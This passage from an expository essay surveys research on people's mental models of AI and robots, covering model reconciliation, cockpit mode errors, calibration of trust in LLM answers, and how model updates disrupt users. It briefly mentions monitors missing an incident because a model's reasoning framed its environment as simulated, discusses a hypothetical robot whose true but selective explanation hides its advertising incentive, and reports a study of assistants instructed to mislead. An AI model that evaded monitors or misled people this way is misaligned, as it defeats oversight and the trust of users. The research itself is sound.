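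Listing every difference between the models would also be safe, but in a real building the list could be enormous. A longer explanation may also make people more confident, whether or not it is right.

The 2017 paper uses the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who does not know this sees a pointless extra step. The person's model differs from the robot's in several details, but telling the person that Fetch must tuck in its arm to move is enough to explain the plan. A robot could avoid the need for explanations by doing what people expect, but Fetch would then risk a fall, and in the office example the short corridor is impassable.

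### What this kind of explanation assumes

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the person's model. In practice, it has to guess. If it wrongly guesses that the person has seen the cabinet, it will calculate that its route needs no explanation and say nothing. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, found that every system in their survey that corrected a person's model of a task also assumed its estimate of that model was accurate.

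A question from the person can make up for a bad guess. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user asks something like "why not the short corridor?", and the planner adds that route as a requirement and plans again. In the office, it would find that no such route exists. The planner doesn't need a model of the person for this, but the person has to think of the right question, and someone who has never heard of the courtyard cannot ask about it.

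The method also assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot. That is reasonable with three routes, but not in chess. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves knew the rules, the position and the aim of the game, so there was nothing in M_H to correct. A perfect planner with their model would have found AlphaZero's best moves without help. Those moves therefore needed no explanation by the definition above, yet the grandmasters often did not find them. They lacked knowledge of what follows from the rules, which model reconciliation assumes a person can always work out.

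Both models must also share a vocabulary. "A cabinet blocks the short corridor" works as a correction because both models contain cabinets and corridors. If the robot's map consisted only of small patches of floor, each with a number for how hard it is to cross, the shortest correction might be a list of several hundred numbers. The robot would have to translate that list through the correspondence c before the list could explain anything, and the shortest correction in the robot's terms might not be the shortest in the person's.

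Even with a shared vocabulary, there may be several shortest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that people value some more than others although they are formally equivalent. The choice matters most when the machine has an incentive to mislead. Suppose the robot's designers also reward it for passing an advertising screen in the long corridor, and the reward is large enough that it would go that way even if the short corridor were clear. "A cabinet blocks the short corridor" is still true and still makes the long corridor the best route in the person's model, so it satisfies the definition without mentioning the advertising. The person could learn that the robot would take the long corridor anyway by asking what it would do if somebody moved the cabinet, provided that it answered honestly.

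Finally, the robot's explanations change the person's model to match its own, even when the robot is wrong. If it has mistaken a reflection in a glass door for a cabinet, a successful explanation gives the person the same false belief. Chakraborti and colleagues let the person correct the robot instead, but the person needs some independent knowledge of the corridor to do so. In Anthropic's tests, automated monitors that look for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

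## What people and machines believe about each other

Model reconciliation corrects a person's beliefs about a robot. Those beliefs form a second-order model, which is one party's model of the other party's model. The cat's owner has a model of the living room and another of the machine that monitors it, including what the machine can detect and when it sends an alert. The machine may also have a model of the owner.

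Zahedi and colleagues point out that a machine's behaviour can surprise a person who has a wrong model of the machine. This can happen even if both have the same correct model of the domain. Suppose the owner sees the cat leave the room on the live video, and the machine registers it too. The owner expects an alert, but none comes because the machine reports only absences of more than an hour. So far, the owner is wrong only about the machine. But if the cat leaves when the owner isn't watching the video, the owner will take the lack of an alert to mean that the cat is still in the room, and will be wrong about the cat too.

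Beliefs can nest further, for instance if the owner assumes the machine knows that the owner is on holiday. Zahedi and colleagues leave out such cases because people rarely reason through many levels.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Airline pilots ran into this problem when computers took over much of the flying. A flight management system can fly a plane from takeoff to landing, and it gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Many of its functions have several modes, or settings that determine how the system responds. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another.

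Sarter and Woods give the example of a crash at Bangalore, where an airliner came down short of the runway. The pilot had put the plane into a mode called OPEN DESCENT without realising it. In this mode, the engines idle and the automation maintains speed by descending, regardless of any altitude limits the crew has programmed. Pilots could activate the mode by selecting a lower altitude and pulling a knob, but if the plane was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, selecting a lower one was enough. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the plane was so close to the target, and so had no reason to check the display for a change of mode. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

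Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a mission in a simulator. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65% were unaware that the automation was controlling the thrust, so they did not switch it off. Only four pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had just followed the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Later, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of several ways to do this, and 14 pilots also believed that at least one wrong method would work.

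Some pilots entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the plane did not respond. They apparently expected the machine to understand what they wanted from the new target alone, as a human colleague would have.

Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that flexible technology requires its users to know more about the system and keep track of its current mode. This becomes harder when a system changes modes by itself, for example on reaching a programmed altitude. Confused users of older devices had to do something before anything went wrong, but with newer devices a problem can arise even if they do nothing.

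### Two state diagrams

Engineers can look for such traps by drawing both the machine and the user's idea of it as state diagrams, which show the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. Suppose the owner controls the cat camera with a single button in a phone app that does not display the camera's state. After detecting no movement for an hour, the camera films less often to save power, but it still sends alerts.

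| Camera's state | After a press | After an hour without movement |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Watching | Off |
| Watching | Off | Saving power |
| Saving power | Watching | Saving power |

The owner believes that the camera is either off or on and that every press switches between the two. In the owner's diagram, "watching" and "saving power" are therefore a single state, "on". Running both diagrams on the same events shows what goes wrong:

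| Event | Camera | Owner's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off |
| Press | Watching | On |
| Hour without movement | Saving power | On |
| Press | Watching | Off |
| Press | Off | On |

At the end, the owner is relying on alerts that will never come. The camera can be in three states and the owner can hold two beliefs about it, which makes six combinations. An engineer who traces every possible sequence of events will find that all six can occur. In three of them, the owner is wrong about whether the camera is on.

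Merging two states is not always a mistake. Let φ map each state of the machine to the user's state, and let T and U be the rules by which an event e changes the state in the machine's diagram and the user's. The user stays right about the machine if they start out right and, for every state s and every event e,

φ(T(s, e)) = U(φ(s), e).

De Blanc required something similar of the map between an agent's old and new models. Here the condition fails for the button, because a press turns the camera off if it is watching but leaves it on if it is saving power. U(on, press) would have to be both "off" and "on". The owner's diagram can't be correct with only these two states, however much experience the owner has.

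The manufacturer could fix this by making a press turn the camera off in both cases. The owner would still not know about the power-saving state, but would always be right about whether the camera was on. Or the app could display the power-saving state. Sarter and Woods recommend both simpler modes and better displays, including ones that show what the automation has done and what it is about to do. They also recommend training, but warn that people who can recite facts about a system may not use them when it matters. Some of the pilots who mishandled the aborted takeoff could describe the mode settings correctly afterwards.

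### Predicting a language model from a few answers

Nobody can draw a diagram like this for a language model. Its users see how it answers some questions and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. Let b(x | f) be a person's probability that the model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) the same probability after the person has seen the model's answer to another question, x′. The change in belief is

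Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

The researchers collected 18,972 judgements of this kind about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from mathematics to law and moral philosophy. For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and showed participants more of those. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked the first higher 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

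Vafa and colleagues illustrate the risk with two models that can both do arithmetic. One can do nothing else, and its user notices this. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Its user concludes that it can do all mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

| What the model can do | What the user gives it | Correct answers |
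|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Arithmetic and multivariable calculus | Arithmetic and both kinds of calculus | 200 of 300 (67%) |

The more capable model is at least as good on every question, yet a larger share of the answers its user receives are wrong. Whether the user is worse off depends on how harmful errors are. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −α, the simpler model's answers are worth 100 in total and the more capable model's are worth 200 − 100α. The more capable model is better when α is below 1 and worse when α is above 1.

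The same costs determine when it makes sense to use a model at all. On average, using it pays if b − α(1 − b) ≥ 0, which means

b ≥ α/(1 + α).

This threshold is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. To measure how well people's expectations fit a model, Vafa and colleagues gave each prediction a score of

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then rescaled the average so that it lies between 0 and 1. These are the scores for four of the eight models:

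| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. A plausible reason is that people form a better first impression of a better model, so they also expect more of it on the questions it will get wrong.

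But the reversal is smaller than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly one minus people's average confidence on them. That confidence was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. With 500 sampled question pairs per model, such a small difference could be partly due to chance. The confidence figures were also BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing one answer, whereas regular users see many. The study is better evidence that people misjudge which questions a model will get wrong than that they do so more with stronger models. All eight models are also much less capable than current ones.

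### Expecting a machine to be like a person

People's guesses would be reasonable if the model were a person. For example, someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. In a small additional experiment, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers from people and language models without telling participants which were which. Participants' confidence tracked other people's accuracy better than the language models' accuracy. The test covered only chemistry and logic questions, and the human answers came from 15 people.

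*Human Learning about AI* (2024) uses the term "human projection" for people's habit of predicting an AI's performance on a task from how hard the task is for humans. In its laboratory experiments, participants relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance on maths tasks, although the two were unrelated. Their beliefs could remain wrong even after they had seen many results. When the researchers made the AI seem less like a person, fewer participants used it where they should not have. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

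People also project their preferences onto AI models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in various decisions. Their average predictions were substantially closer to the average human choices than to GPT-4o's.

Human difficulty is sometimes a good guide, though. *SciPredict* (2026) had language models predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, and they were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier. The experts' ratings also predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own difficulty ratings did. The two sets of results are compatible if human difficulty predicts a machine's errors in some domains but not in others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as "jagged" because they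 perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. It proposes measuring each model's strengths and weaknesses, which would give users a better guide than their own sense of what is difficult.

Users might also ask the model what it can do, but *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models are overconfident about which tasks they will solve. Their internal activity may be a better guide. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes on models' activity just before the models began to answer maths and programming questions, and the probes could predict which answers would be right. The difficulty the probes measured differed systematically from human judgements and depended on how the model generated its answers. A developer could use such probes to warn users that a question is hard for the model in its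 current setting, though the probes were not always reliable.

### How people react to surprising errors

If people expect the tasks they find easy to be easy for machines too, an error on an easy task should reduce their confidence more than an error on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 people and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

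Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they got to use the tool and paid that price rather than their bid, so it was in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference to people's bids, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People bid $0.23 on average after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. There could still be an effect of a few cents, which would be as large as the effect of two extra errors. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones.

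The bids also fell much less than the success rates did. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid 50 cents times the probability of success, so the bids correspond to probabilities of 54%, 48% and 42%, while participants had seen success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. Caution about losing money may explain part of this. Participants also had to write their own instructions, so a low bid may reflect doubts about themselves as well as about the tool.

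Anthis and colleagues suggest that it may matter whether people can see the pattern in a machine's errors, not whether the pattern is human. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else, but people don't find this confusing. In their experiment, both patterns were easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. Errors in everyday use are usually much harder to sort. The explanation is therefore plausible but untested, and the researchers propose testing it by varying how easy the pattern is to learn.

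A person's idea of a machine may change during a conversation. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, analysed a large collection of chats from 2023. From their second message onwards, users wrote in some ways more as they would to a person, with shorter messages and more thanks. Schneider and colleagues conjecture that users begin by addressing a machine and start to treat it as a person after reading a fluent reply. This is possible, but the evidence is indirect. A first message would be longer anyway because it has to explain the task, and people mostly say thank you at the end.

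Correct feedback can improve a person's model of a machine. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. Participants also wrote down what they wanted the robot to learn from each set. A language model matched these intentions to a list of concepts, and the researchers defined the mismatch as

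1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned) / (number of concepts learned).

Suppose a participant wants to teach "all colours different" and "all shapes different" but shows a set with three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only the colour rule. Richter and colleagues give this lesson a mismatch of 0.5, but their formula gives 0 because everything the robot learned was intended. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5.

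Participants who received feedback based on their intentions taught the robot better than those who heard only how well it was doing or received no feedback, and they had fewer misconceptions about how it learned. However, the score does not measure misconceptions directly, because the participant in the example may understand how the robot learns and simply have picked the wrong token.

### Inferring a person's beliefs from actions

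A device could try to prevent mode errors by questioning any action that does not fit what the user wants. Sarter and Woods point out that the device would have to work out what the user wants, or it would interrupt people constantly. To work this out, it needs a model of the user.

Methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour usually assume that people act optimally, apart from random slips or known biases. But someone with a false belief about how a device works makes the same mistake every time. An alternative method assumes that people act sensibly given how they think the device works, and estimates those beliefs from their actions. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this method modelled people more accurately. It could help machines that share control of a vehicle or other device with a person, or that have to learn a person's preferences.

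The cat camera shows why this matters. Suppose the camera is saving power and the owner presses the button once. A machine that assumes the owner knows all three states will conclude that the owner wanted the camera to start watching again, because that is what a press does. Now suppose the machine also considers that the owner may know only "off" and "on". It gives this a probability of 0.7, and thinks the owner is equally likely to want the camera off or watching. There are then four possibilities:

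| Owner wants | States the owner knows | Prior probability | What the owner would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Two | 0.35 | Press once |
| Off | All three | 0.15 | Press twice |
| Watching | Two | 0.35 | Nothing |
| Watching | All three | 0.15 | Press once |

Only two of these fit a single press, so the probability that the owner wants the camera off is

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 70%.

The machine has now reversed the conclusion it reached by assuming that the owner knew the rules. It could switch the camera off or, since 70% is not very certain, ask.

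This kind of inference is also limited because a single press fits both an owner with a false belief who wants the camera off and a well-informed owner who wants it to watch. To separate beliefs from goals, the machine needs other evidence, such as what the owner did when the goal was obvious. Otherwise its conclusion depends mainly on the prior probability of 0.7, and it may mistake a false belief for a preference and keep acting on a wish the owner never had.

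### Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings to others, including ones that differ from one's own. The classic test is a story about a false belief. An owner leaves a cat on the rug and goes out, and a neighbour then carries the cat to the kitchen without telling the owner. The person being tested is asked where the owner will look first. The right answer is the rug, even though the person answering knows the cat is in the kitchen.

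A language model that gives the right answer may be keeping track of what the owner knows. But it may also have learned from the many versions of this story in its training data that the answer is usually the first place mentioned. Small changes to the story can separate these explanations:

| What happens | Where the owner will look | Cat's first place | Cat's present place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour moves the cat secretly | Rug | Rug | Kitchen |
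| The owner watches the move on the camera | Kitchen | Rug | Kitchen |
| The neighbour texts that the cat is in the kitchen, but it never left the rug | Kitchen | Rug | Rug |

Always naming the first location gives the right answer only for the original story, and always naming the current location works only for the second. A model that answers correctly for all three stories must be using a better method, though that method could still be a more complicated shortcut.

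The dispute over these tests is largely about how much the variations can prove. Sceptics can point out that success on familiar material is weak evidence of success on changed versions, as GPT-5's failures on altered illusions showed. Defenders can answer that a system that correctly predicts people's beliefs across many unfamiliar stories has a second-order model in the sense that matters for prediction, even if it computes that model from a bundle of rules, as Othello-GPT seems to compute its board. People may also fail an altered story because they misread it, so researchers should test them on the same variations.

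In Chen's tests, models estimated how blur and illusions affect people. These tests are closer to what the cat's owner needs than the evidence from stories, because the machine has to work out what a person perceives, not just read it. But they still show only whether the machine can answer a question about people.

A machine could correctly say that the owner will look on the rug and still not tell the owner that the cat has moved. People who can do the first can usually do the second, so we expect the same of a machine that passes the test. This is another example of the human generalization function, and it may be wrong here too. A more useful test would let the machine message the owner, without asking it about beliefs, and check whether it corrects the owner in the first and third stories but not in the second.

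## Trust and reliance

Even a machine that corrects its owner's false beliefs will sometimes be wrong, so the owner has to decide when to accept what it reports and when to check. Trust is an attitude. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) favour a definition in which people trust an agent if they expect it to help with their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is an act, such as going out for the evening because the machine reports that the cat is indoors. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, mainly how often it is right.

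Trust in a model and reliance on it do not always go together. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most software engineers reported caution about using a language model's output without review, but roughly half often consulted models before documentation or colleagues. An engineer can be wary of unreviewed output and still consult a model first, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor measure of use.

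Reliance is well placed if a person uses the machine where it is right and not where it is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls accepting a wrong output overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. Suppose the machine sends the cat's owner 100 reports. All 80 daytime reports are right, but all 20 night reports are wrong because the machine mistakes a fur cushion for the cat. The owner has time to check 20 reports and knows that the machine is right 80% of the time.

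| What the owner does | Checks at night | Checks at lunchtime |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on a correct report | 80 | 60 |
| Relies on a wrong report | 0 | 20 |
| Checks a correct report | 0 | 20 |
| Checks a wrong report | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, the owner's average trust and the number of reports the owner relies on are exactly right. But the owner who checks at lunchtime accepts every wrong report. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues call trust appropriate if the probability a person gives to the machine's success equals the actual probability. They apply this definition to a particular task, so it can be tested separately for day and night. The lunchtime checker would say 80% for both, but the right answers are 100% for day and 0% for night.

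### What people infer from an answer

Users of a language model usually have to judge each answer from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well users do this. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, a probability calculated from its output scores and not shown to participants.

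They used two measures. Calibration error sorts the answers into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|,

where N is the number of answers. Suppose someone is 90% confident in 50 answers and 60% confident in another 50, and 30 answers in each group are right. The calibration error is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Discrimination is the probability that a random correct answer received more confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The person in this example is at 0.5, because the answers that inspired more confidence were right no more often.

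The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between people and the model on these measures.

| Measure | Model | Model's own confidence | People, usual explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
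| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the usual explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. Their internal scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations did little better than guessing.

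The choice of questions may explain part of people's overconfidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a large sample of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which its confidence was low. Participants who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain why participants could hardly tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

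Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a short statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence, whatever the model's real confidence was. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence. This closed 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. The calibration gap shrank by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2, and people became better calibrated than GPT-4o mini. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data. Averaged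 over all the boundaries they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203, still lower than with the usual explanations.

All three models are very old, and no one seems to have directly replicated the results with current ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 newer models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Better accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to have closed the gaps.

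*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the nearest follow-up with human participants. High school graduates judged answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to entrance-exam problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the study's published precision and recall.

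| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports a weaker claim, since reasoning and one-sided arguments both raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. Arguments on both sides were the only condition in which acceptance clearly rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. But the fall, from 53% to 47%, could easily be chance, because each condition had just 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each.

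Explanations can also make people think they understand the model better than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Feedback and warnings

People might learn from experience when a machine deserves trust, if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer in some conditions and always for the wrong one in others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adopted the assistant's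 position in the fifth 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

Feedback did not protect people from being misled. The first experiment used GPT-4.5 and ended with a question that the participant had felt least sure about. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded participants to switch answers 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a false answer, it succeeded 96% of the time. The good record made participants' trust more accurate on average, but it also left them more vulnerable when the assistant was wrong.

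Participants noticed that the unhelpful assistant was often wrong but could not tell why. They rated honest error and an instruction to mislead as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The assistant had in fact been instructed to mislead, so giving it better information would not have helped. Jones and colleagues used assistants that were instructed to persuade, so the success rates probably overstate how often ordinary mistakes would sway people. The need for feedback is likely to be more general, because people don't learn about errors in cases they never check.

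A machine could make up for missing feedback by flagging its doubtful answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to only the wrong statements. People's acceptance of these fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. In practice, nobody knows in advance which statements are wrong. When the model's own uncertainty triggered the hedges, acceptance of the wrong statements it left unhedged rose from 56% to 62%. A plausible reason for this small rise is that once a machine hedges some statements, people may assume the others are correct.

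A model that withholds doubtful answers altogether also withholds many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has a discrimination of 0.71, which is typical of published results. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### When a better machine makes a worse team

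What people learn about a machine can also go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a machine to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The machine is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces mistakes on elderly patients.

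Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 300 of them elderly, and the doctor is always right when she examines a case herself.

| Situation | Machine's errors on elderly patients | Machine's errors on younger patients | Cases the doctor examines | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 50 | 700 younger | 0 |
| After it, with old habits | 20 | 0 | 700 younger | 20 |
| After it, with new habits | 20 | 0 | 300 elderly | 0 |

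After the update, the machine makes 30 fewer errors, but the doctor and the machine together make 20 more. If the doctor knew which cases the machine now gets wrong, the update would spare her 400 examinations.

Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an update as

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

Here C is 930/950, or about 0.98. This score understates the damage because it counts all cases equally, while the damage occurs only where the doctor relies on the machine. Among those 300 patients, the new version keeps 280 of the old version's correct predictions, or 93%. The researchers therefore also define a stricter, local compatibility, which requires that the update add no errors where the user trusts the machine.

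One experiment tested how updating a machine affects its teamwork with people. Online workers played a game in which they sorted objects with the help of a machine called Marvin. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for working out the answer themselves. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. Workers could profit only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. If the new errors were on other objects, teams did worse than with no update, until the workers had learned the new pattern.

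Ordinary training does little to stop an updated model from making errors on cases the old version got right. In one study, classifiers for three real prediction problems were retrained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, and the new versions kept only 40% to 76% of the old versions' correct predictions. Adding a penalty for these errors made updates more compatible. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility reduced it more.

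Developers now replace models every few months. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, note that Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026. They had successive models judge how relevant a text was to a search query, using the same prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but it misjudged about a tenth of the items that the older version had judged correctly (5.7% of all items). GPT-5 mini misjudged nearly half of the items that GPT-4o mini had judged correctly (28% of all items). Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8, the figure was only 2.3% of all items, so frequent small updates may disrupt users less than rare large ones.

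Average accuracy can hide such shifts. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained models further on medical or legal questions and then tested them on other subjects. Accuracy on those subjects changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7% to 13% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Training the new version to keep the old one's decisions on sample questions reduced unintended changes by a factor of three to seven in several types of update.

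The doctor would need time to notice a shift. If the new version is wrong about one elderly patient in 15, she will see about 15 of them before the first error, and she learns of each error only when the patient does or doesn't return to hospital. If a new version arrives every three months, she could spend much of that time relying on an outdated idea of the machine. Users also tend to assume that updates are improvements. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, found that people judged an update to a simple game-playing agent more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in a situation where their results differed most.

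However, an update cannot cause more errors than the new version makes in total, which is 20 in the doctor's case. A version that made one error in 1,000 cases would be worth having whichever case it got wrong, although she might take years to find the error.

### Whether teams beat their best member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people and machines together usually did no better than the better of the two alone. They should have done better if people had relied on the machines only where the machines were right. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two. On average, combining them helped when people were better than the machine and hurt when the machine was better. Results were also worse for making decisions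 than for creating content.

Most of the systems in the earlier review were classifiers that predate current language models, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss was not detectable in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found a similar pattern with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35.

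The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The standard is also slightly unfair to teams. If a person and a machine are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher, and picking the higher scorer afterwards overstates its ability. The experiments varied so much that neither average predicts the result for a particular task.

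Simple arithmetic shows how a team can fall short. If a person overrides n of the machine's answers, the expected number of correct answers changes by

n(h − a),

where h is the person's accuracy on those questions and a is the machine's. Suppose the machine alone gets 90 of 100 questions right and the person gets 70. Overriding ten answers at random changes the total by 10 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −2. If the person overrides exactly the ten wrong answers and is right on seven of them, the team gets 97. Being worse on average does not stop the person from helping, but the person has to know which answers to override.

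In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who departed from the model's answer to a multiple-choice question were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Matching the wording of the model's answers to its confidence helped participants tell which answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate because they had no better answers to replace the doubtful ones with. A doctor who can examine the patient is in a better position, since the examination may point to a different answer.

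### More human-like or usefully different

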